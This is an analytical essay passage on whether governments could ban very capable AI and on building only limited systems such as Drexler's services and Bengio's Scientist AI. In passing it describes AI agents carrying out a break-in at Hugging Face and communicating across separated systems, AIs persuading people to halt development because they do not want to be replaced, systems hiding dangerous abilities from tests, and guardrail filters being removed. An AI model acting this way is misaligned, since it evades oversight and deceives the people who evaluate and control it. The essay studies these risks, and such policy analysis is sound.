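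Cadets and staff at the American military academy at West Point agreed, in a discussion with Chalmers, that their government would not try to prevent AI beyond the human level, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

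### Three routes to a ban

Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways in which humanity might overcome these obstacles. One is that governments, after a long public debate, might conclude that building very capable AI would be wrong, much as people came to reject chattel slavery. That example is encouraging because slavery was extremely profitable, but abolition took generations and, in the United States, a civil war. Rulers might also ban AI because it threatened their own position.

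Alternatively, AI systems more capable than today's might persuade people to stop building more powerful ones, perhaps because the systems did not want to be replaced. The systems would have to be persuasive enough to overcome all three obstacles but not yet dangerous, and people would have to trust advice that also served the systems' interests.

The last route is through accidents. A disaster could convince people of the danger, and whatever caused it would be an obvious thing for governments to ban. Larger disasters are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to occur. For example, suppose a minor accident has a 50% chance of happening and would then have a 2% chance of leading to a ban, while a disaster that kills a million people has a 5% chance of happening and would then have a 60% chance of leading to one. The minor accident contributes a 1% chance of a ban and the disaster a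 3% chance, so the likelier route to a ban involves a million deaths. Cappelen and colleagues add that a near miss, or even a faked accident, might be enough.

Besides the accident being large enough, people would have to see that AI caused it and that no simple repair would prevent another. AI agents clearly carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, but it did not convince people that a simple repair would be inadequate. LeCun, for example, considers such incidents preventable. Even the employees, whose letter appeared about two weeks later, did not ask for a ban.

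Cappelen and colleagues infer that preventing AI accidents can have a hidden downside. They imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. They suggest that safety researchers should also prepare to use accidents as arguments for a ban. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, and the example is a poor reason for doing so, because people in the city would certainly die for a ban that might never come. Investigating near misses and publishing the results would provide some of the same warning without the deaths.

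### What earlier bans and taboos show

Governments have agreed to ban chemical weapons, and strong taboos have held back human cloning, though both are technically possible. But chemical weapons are of limited use to an army with modern alternatives, and cloning people has never promised large profits. Very capable AI would attract far more money and military interest. The chemical weapons treaty has also failed at times. Syria joined in 2013, and international inspectors later found that its forces had used such weapons again.

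Accidents have stopped or slowed other technologies. The Hindenburg disaster of 1937 ended the development of passenger airships. Cappelen and colleagues write that nobody in the United States has built a nuclear power plant from scratch since the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, which injured no one. (Two new reactors have started up at an existing plant in Georgia since 2023.) These cases show that how frightening an accident is can matter more than how many people it kills. But both technologies had good substitutes, since travellers could take aeroplanes and power companies could burn coal and gas. A country that gave up very capable AI might have no substitute.

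Many deadly technologies are still in use. Cappelen and colleagues point out that air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars more than a million, yet people have not banned either. None of the successful bans has lasted close to a thousand years.

### Where to draw the line and how long to hold it

A ban on very capable AI has to specify what it forbids. If governments allowed present systems and banned AGI, developers could approach AGI in small steps and argue each time that they had not reached it. Cappelen and colleagues consider bans that would be easier to interpret, on all machine learning or even on programming languages. These bans would destroy much of the modern economy, so few countries would accept them.

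Limiting the number of calculations used to train an AI is a compromise. Inspectors can measure that number, but nobody knows how many calculations it takes to produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues therefore set the limit low and would let governments change it. They would also permit specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Their approach could fail if someone found a way to build AI with little computing power.

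Cappelen and colleagues require a ban to last for thousands of years because they are asking whether it could save humanity without help from alignment or oversight. To have a 90% chance of lasting 2,000 years, a ban could have at most about a 0.005% chance of collapsing in any one year. No international agreement has come close to demonstrating that kind of stability. For a 90% chance of lasting 30 years, the yearly chance of collapse could be about 0.35%, nearly seventy times as high.

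Scher and colleagues want the shorter kind of ban, lasting decades, to give researchers time to make alignment more likely to succeed. This ban would not be a complete survival story, because very capable AI could still arrive after governments lifted it. If researchers did not solve alignment in those decades, governments would face the same choice as before. They might also have to weigh the danger of building superintelligence themselves against the danger that someone else was building it in secret.

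A temporary ban can create a new danger when it ends. McAleese mentions the possibility of a "hardware overhang", in which computers keep improving during the ban and the first developer to resume work makes a very large jump in capability. The treaty proposal acknowledges a related weakness. Because it would let existing chips stay in use, a country that abandoned the agreement might be able to build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would add perhaps a decade of warning, but it would also deprive people of the AI they already use.

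### The power to enforce a ban

An authority that can locate every large collection of chips, question researchers and disrupt foreign projects could abuse those powers. Governments might use inspections to steal trade secrets or harass critics. Scher and colleagues reply that states already have many of these powers, since they inspect nuclear sites, control exports and restrict the publication of some nuclear research. They suggest that narrow legal limits, transparency and shared international control would reduce the risk of abuse.

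They also argue that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it and gain more power than any government has ever had. This is a good answer to people who expect superintelligence soon, since they face a choice between two concentrations of power. People who think superintelligence is far away or impossible have less reason to accept it, because the only concentration of power they expect is the inspectors'.

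A ban might also give an advantage to the countries that enforce it. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China the leading role because no agreement could work without them. Smaller countries would have to trust that neither was continuing in secret, and the two might use their position to keep others out of legitimate AI work. Adding more countries to the treaty's governing council would help, though Scher and colleagues warn that a larger council would be slower to respond to new dangers.

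### What a delay would cost

A ban would also postpone the benefits of very capable AI, which might include cures for most diseases. In a new paper, the philosopher Bostrom writes that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). He means that without superintelligence everyone alive today will die of something, and that superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths.

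In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease. He considers only the interests of people who already exist and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

A simplified calculation shows how he can reach such a conclusion. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and superintelligence would extend this to 1,000 years if it went well and kill everyone at once if it went badly. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the average person could expect to live another (1 − p) × 1,000 years, which is more than 40 years as long as p is below 96%.

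Governments could also build superintelligence later, when it might be safer, instead of now or never. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would lose 60 million lives. If McAleese is right that a year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, the same delay would save 80 million lives in expectation, which makes it just worthwhile. If a year of research lowered the risk by only half a point, the delay would save 40 million lives, fewer than it lost. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how fast safety research progresses and on whether AI really could prevent nearly all deaths.

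The case for delay also depends on whose interests count. The sixty million deaths that occur each year do not end humanity, as extinction would. McAleese considers only existential risk, and compares the one-percentage-point reduction from a year's delay with the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers, which is about 0.0001% a year. Human-made dangers such as engineered pathogens are larger, but he estimates that they would have to add about one percentage point a year before a delay increased the total risk. Bostrom acknowledges in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he has left out other important factors, including the reduction of existential risk for its own sake, so his conclusion does not settle what governments should do overall.

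In many of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to advance quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it fully, so that researchers can study the actual system instead of guessing about it. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, finds Bostrom's case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that the race may kill him before he turns 65. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping earlier because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and a pause after that point would come too late. They also doubt that AGI could quickly solve alignment during such a pause, because people could not be sure that the AGI doing the research was aligned.

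Much of this disagreement is about how much warning people would get. A short pause at the end works well if capability rises gradually and tests detect danger in time. Stopping earlier would be safer if a system could hide its abilities or if the last steps were very fast.

### Whether a ban presupposes an all-powerful AI

Ball rejects bans that governments would enforce by threatening to bomb data centres, but he would accept a ban if he believed in near-instant nanotechnology. The whole dispute therefore seems to depend on whether AI could be practically all-powerful.

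But a belief can be enough to justify a ban without being required for one. Ball opposes a ban because he considers an existential catastrophe highly unlikely, and instant nanotechnology is only one thing that could make it likely. One reader of his essay replies that an AI would not have to be all-knowing or almighty to take power. It could manipulate people as a human dictator does, if it were much better at it. To support a ban, this reader needs only to believe that AI might become stronger than humanity's defences. The table shows how different beliefs about AI's power affect the case.

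| Belief about very capable AI | What it implies for a ban |
|---|---|
| It could overpower humanity almost at once | People must stop well before building it, because they would have no time to react |
| It could overcome human defences over several years | A ban would help, but stronger defences might help as well |
| It would be dangerous only if people gave it control of the economy or the army | Governments could restrict its use instead of banning it |
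| It could never threaten humanity's survival or control | A ban would have to rest on other dangers, such as unemployment or ordinary misuse |

Scher and colleagues sometimes assume that superintelligence would be very powerful. They write that it might produce advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation, and that at least one catastrophic technology would almost certainly be too difficult to defend against. Readers who share Ball's view of intelligence will find this unconvincing. But their main argument is that governments should not accept even a 10% chance of extinction, since they regulate nuclear power stations to prevent far smaller and less likely disasters. Someone could reach 10% without assuming nanotechnology, for example by giving some weight to gradual loss of control and to ordinary weapons.

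A legal version of the argument assumes even less. Druzin and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that the principle, together with the human right to life, already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, although most experts who warn of the danger do not call it highly probable. This is a strong reason to do something but a weaker reason for a ban, because a ban could also cause lasting harm, through lost cures or abuse of power. Lawyers also disagree about exactly what the principle requires.

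Ball also has a constitutional objection, which does not depend on how powerful AI is. He regards choosing an AI's values as expression, which the American constitution protects from government control. But he says building data centres and installing chips do not seem like speech to him. His objection would therefore apply more to the treaty's limits on research than to its limits on computing.

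### Whether banning the impossible costs nothing

Supporters of a ban might argue that sceptics would lose nothing by supporting one. Nobody could have built very capable AI anyway if it is impossible, and a ban could save humanity if the sceptics are wrong. On this view, someone like Landgrebe, who compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine, could sign the Statement on Superintelligence.

A ban on something impossible is harmless only if it covers nothing else. A law against perpetual motion machines would restrict almost nothing, because inspectors could wait for someone to build one. If they waited for someone to build superintelligence, it might be too late to stop it. Regulators would have to ban earlier steps that they can measure, such as large training runs, unregistered chips and certain kinds of research. Many of these are useful, so the ban would block useful work even if superintelligence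 were impossible.

Scher and colleagues' treaty would ban new models on the scale of ones people already use. If superintelligence is impossible, the world would give up better tools for translation, medical research and programming without reducing existential risk, and would still have to pay for the inspections. A sceptic could reasonably support the statement but oppose the treaty.

The sceptic might still accept some of these burdens as a precaution. How much to accept depends on how confident the sceptic is that very capable AI is impossible and on how much the ban would restrict. Keeping better records of who owns advanced chips would be a small burden and would make a later ban easier to enforce. Prohibiting most AI research would be a large burden to accept as a precaution against something the sceptic was almost sure could not happen.

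## Building only limited systems

Governments could forbid very capable AI and still let companies build a lot of useful AI. Critch and Krueger raise this possibility while discussing how hard it would be to make prepotent AI (AI that transforms the world and can't be stopped) safe for people. They consider trying to do so an unnecessary risk from many perspectives, and ask, "why not build highly beneficial non-prepotent AI instead?"

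Developers might not know which systems people could still stop. Critch and Krueger warn that developers who reject every system with alarming abilities may end up selecting systems that hide those abilities. Several researchers have therefore proposed designs that leave out something a dangerous AI would need, so that safety does not depend on tests alone.

### What the designs leave out

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, might translate better than any human and draw on extensive knowledge of history and science, but it would stop once it had delivered the translation. Together, enough services could do almost any intellectual work, including developing new services, while people chose the goals.

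Drexler accepts that AI could become superintelligent and speed up its own development, but he denies that these abilities have to belong to an agent with open-ended goals. The instrumental convergence thesis applies less to a service, since a program that has to return a translation within a minute gains little from money or power. His model is partly a forecast that developers will build services anyway and partly a recommendation that they do so. The forecast could lower someone's estimate of the chance of a takeover, but the chance itself would fall only if developers acted on the recommendation.

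Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. They argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and some means of acting to pose most of the danger of a loss of control. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals, and restricts the system's actions to estimating probabilities in answer to questions. One part of the system generates theories that explain its data, and gives each theory a weight:

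weight ∝ 2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Short theories that fit the data therefore get the most weight. A second part answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose two equally weighted theories describe how a new compound acts in the body, and one implies a 2% chance of liver damage while the other implies 40%. A system that settled on the first theory would report 2%, while Scientist AI would report 21%. Scientist AI would keep no memory from one question to the next.

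Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate the harm from another AI's proposed action and block it if the risk was too high. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the AI it checked, which is a demanding requirement for a design that is still mainly a research plan. Researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on specialized problems, with theories short enough for networks much smaller than those in leading AI systems.

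A hidden goal might still emerge in training. Bengio and colleagues think this unlikely, because a theory containing a hidden agenda would need a longer description, and ten extra bits would divide its weight by 2^10, or 1,024. But that penalty applies to the ideal calculation, which a real network would only approximate, and Bengio and colleagues agree that the problem needs more research.

Aguirre describes AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he proposes not building systems with high levels of all three. For example, a self-driving car has autonomy but does only one job, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything but responds only when prompted. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that hard global limits could hold AI's general capability at about the human level, and that humanity could later decide to go further if it had strong safety guarantees.

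This would make the premise about capability false, as a ban would. Drexler instead challenges the premise that extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity, as do Bengio and colleagues. Aguirre claims in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, that keeping AI as a human tool would bring all of the benefits without the risks. Elsewhere he concedes that the permitted systems would still pose many risks, which is more plausible. Hundreds of millions of human-level systems could be dangerous in the way Karnofsky describes if they were also autonomous.

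### Finding a drug under each restriction

Suppose a company wants a drug for a rare liver disease. An autonomous agent could read the research, choose a protein to target, design molecules, order chemicals, run a robotic laboratory and hire contractors, and it could keep adjusting its plan for months. The table shows how the company might work with limited systems instead.

| Design | What the AI would do | What the company would lose |
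|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Separate programs predict protein shapes, propose molecules, estimate toxicity and plan the chemistry | Coordination, since people would have to notice problems that fall between the programs |
| Scientist AI | Explain the disease, estimate each molecule's chances and suggest experiments for people to run | Speed, since the AI could not change an experiment while it was under way |
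| Aguirre's limit, with low generality | Run the robotic laboratory day and night | Breadth, since the AI could not deal with suppliers or draw on distant fields |
| Aguirre's limit, with low autonomy | Answer questions about any part of the project | Persistence, since work would stop whenever people stopped asking |

Bengio and colleagues would also accept a narrow agent that operated drug-discovery equipment, provided its abilities were too limited for it to escape control.

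Scientist AI could still be good at choosing experiments. It would favour those it expected to reduce its uncertainty most, measured in bits. Suppose it gives equal weight to two theories of the disease. One experiment would come out positive 90% of the time if the first theory is true and 10% of the time if the second is. For another experiment, those figures are 60% and 40%. The uncertainty is one bit before either experiment. The first experiment would leave an average of 0.47 bits and the second 0.97, so the first would provide about 18 times as much information.

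How much time the company lost would depend on how long the other steps took. If each round of laboratory work lasts ten days and people then need a day to choose the next experiment, an agent that chose instantly would shorten the round from eleven days to ten. If robots cut the laboratory work to an hour, the same day of human review would make each round last 25 hours instead of one. Keeping people involved therefore adds little delay while experiments are slow, but the pressure to remove them grows as other steps get faster. Trials on patients would take years in either case.

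### Whether agents would outcompete tools

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would not stay content with limited systems. A "tool AI", in the sense Karnofsky gave the term around 2011, works out the best action and shows it to a person, while an agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driving to the user.

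Branwen argues on economic grounds that people slow machines down. If a human check takes half the time of a trading decision, even infinitely fast software could only double the speed of trading. A firm might gain by removing the person even if the AI was worse in some other respect. Human checks can also stop helping. In chess tournaments where people and computers played as teams, people at first improved on the computers' choices, but from about 2007 teams increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks.

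He also argues that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest toxic dose among 1,000 possible doses. Testing them in order might take nearly 1,000 tests, but choosing each dose based on the previous result, halving the range every time, would take about ten. Branwen's own example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves in the board game Go and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

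Bengio and colleagues use AlphaGo to support the opposite conclusion. They attribute its success to the unlimited practice games it could generate from the rules, and they expect Scientist AI to learn similarly from data generated by its own theories. Neither lesson transfers easily to medicine, because nobody has a set of rules for the human body like the rules of Go, so any system would need real experiments. The dose example shows only that choosing those experiments well matters greatly. A system can choose experiments without carrying them out or having any long-term goal, so this part of Branwen's argument favors an agent less strongly over Scientist AI than over a tool that learns from a fixed set of data.

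Drexler expects competition to give companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. He also thinks people could guide and monitor fast AI research without taking part in every step. This is convincing for a decision a company makes once in several years, such as which disease to study. It is much less convincing for financial trading or defence against a cyberattack, where waiting for a person to approve each action would take too long.

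Branwen's economic prediction has held up well so far. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the leading companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents. Campaigners against developing superintelligence attribute this to user demand in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on their website If Anyone Builds It. Anthropic has since sold agents that write and run code. However, programming suits agents unusually well because it is fast and a computer can check much of the result. METR found that even at Anthropic, AI mostly assisted human researchers.

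The pressure would be weaker if limited systems supplied much of what people want. In the earlier example of a race between two countries, very capable AI gave its builder 6 units of benefit and did 4 units of harm to each country. Suppose a country could get 3 of those 6 units from limited systems, without the harm.

| | Its rival stops | Its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| It builds only limited systems | 3 | −1 |
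| It builds very capable AI | 2 | −2 |

Each country now does better by stopping, whatever its rival does. Bengio and colleagues argue similarly, without numbers, that countries would agree to global rules more easily if they could get many of AI's benefits safely. This is the best reason to develop limited systems even if they cannot match agents. But it would not persuade a government that wanted military superiority over its rival, because limited systems might not provide that.

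### How limited systems could turn into agents

Someone could convert Scientist AI into an agent without retraining it. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that queries Scientist AI about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and queries it again. Anthropic's programming assistant already runs its language model in a similar loop. Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions. This filter might stop an ordinary customer, but an owner or a thief with full access could remove it. Bengio and colleagues say technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties.

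A tool might also recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a person who asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources she has. One of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it run the project. The AI does not have to want anything to recommend this, despite the paper's title. The person could reject the plan or rule out such plans in advance, but a company losing to a competitor might not do either.

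Systems can become dangerous in combination even if nobody intends it. In an example from Critch and Krueger, one group runs an AI that manages machine-learning projects and lacks one crucial ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and the first group's AI finds it and becomes unstoppable. Each group might have passed a safety inspection. Drexler thinks it would be easy to prevent collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems, though he also calls for more study of how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence against relying on keeping systems separate, although the systems that found a way to communicate there were already agents.

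Aguirre describes present systems as highly intelligent and general but limited in autonomy. If he is right, his proposal depends almost entirely on keeping autonomy low, and autonomy may be the easiest of the three qualities to add. Regulators could instead restrict generality, allowing only agents that know about a single field such as chemistry or driving. This limit would be harder to remove, because running a model in a loop can add autonomy but not generality. But it would rule out the most popular AI products, since companies now usually train one large general model and adapt it to many tasks.

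### Why limits on computing go out of date

Autonomy and generality are hard to measure, so regulators may prefer to limit the number of calculations developers use in training. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer calculations to reach the same capability, so a fixed limit becomes less strict. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of L would have to fall to L ÷ 3^t after t years to keep the same capability out of reach. The table starts from their upper limit of 10^24 calculations and shows how long a single H100 chip, running at half speed, would take to reach each limit.

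| Years from now | Limit needed | Time for one chip to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 63 years |
| 5 | 4 × 10^21 | 95 days |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 9 hours |

If the trend continued for ten years, inspectors would have to control individual chips. It may not last that long, since the easiest improvements may run out. But supporters of limited systems have fewer ways to slow it than supporters of a ban. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances general AI. Someone who hopes for better medical AI would want much of that research to continue, since a more efficient training method often works for both medical and general AI.

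Aguirre's proposed agency could lower the limit on training every year, but developers could still make an existing model more capable by giving it tools or letting it work longer on each question, neither of which counts towards that limit. Regulators would therefore have to test finished systems too, including the software around the model.

### Misuse and gradual loss of control

Limited systems would still be useful to people with bad intentions, who would supply the goals that the designers left out of the AI. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons or write propaganda that might swing an election. Drexler accepts that AI services could help bad actors and make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent. Branwen quotes Bostrom's warning that a superintelligent question-answering system could give its operator a decisive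 strategic advantage.

Building only AI systems with low autonomy would give some protection against a group that wanted to seize a country, because a system that only gave advice could not replace soldiers and officials.

Comprehensive services would offer little protection against gradual disempowerment, since Drexler expects them to make it possible to automate human tasks thoroughly. Scientist AI and Aguirre's less autonomous systems would leave more decisions with people, at least formally. But Branwen points out that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers. A manager who approved every recommendation without reading it would have no more influence than if the company had bought an agent instead.

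People might also lose the skills they need to do without AI. Critch and Krueger note that humanity's ability to control or survive a system's effects could decline after its release, so a system that was safe at first could become deadly without changing. They suggest tracking people's attention span, numeracy and literacy to detect this decline. To keep AI stoppable, regulators would also have to check that people could manage without it, for example by having hospitals and power companies switch off their AI systems for a day.
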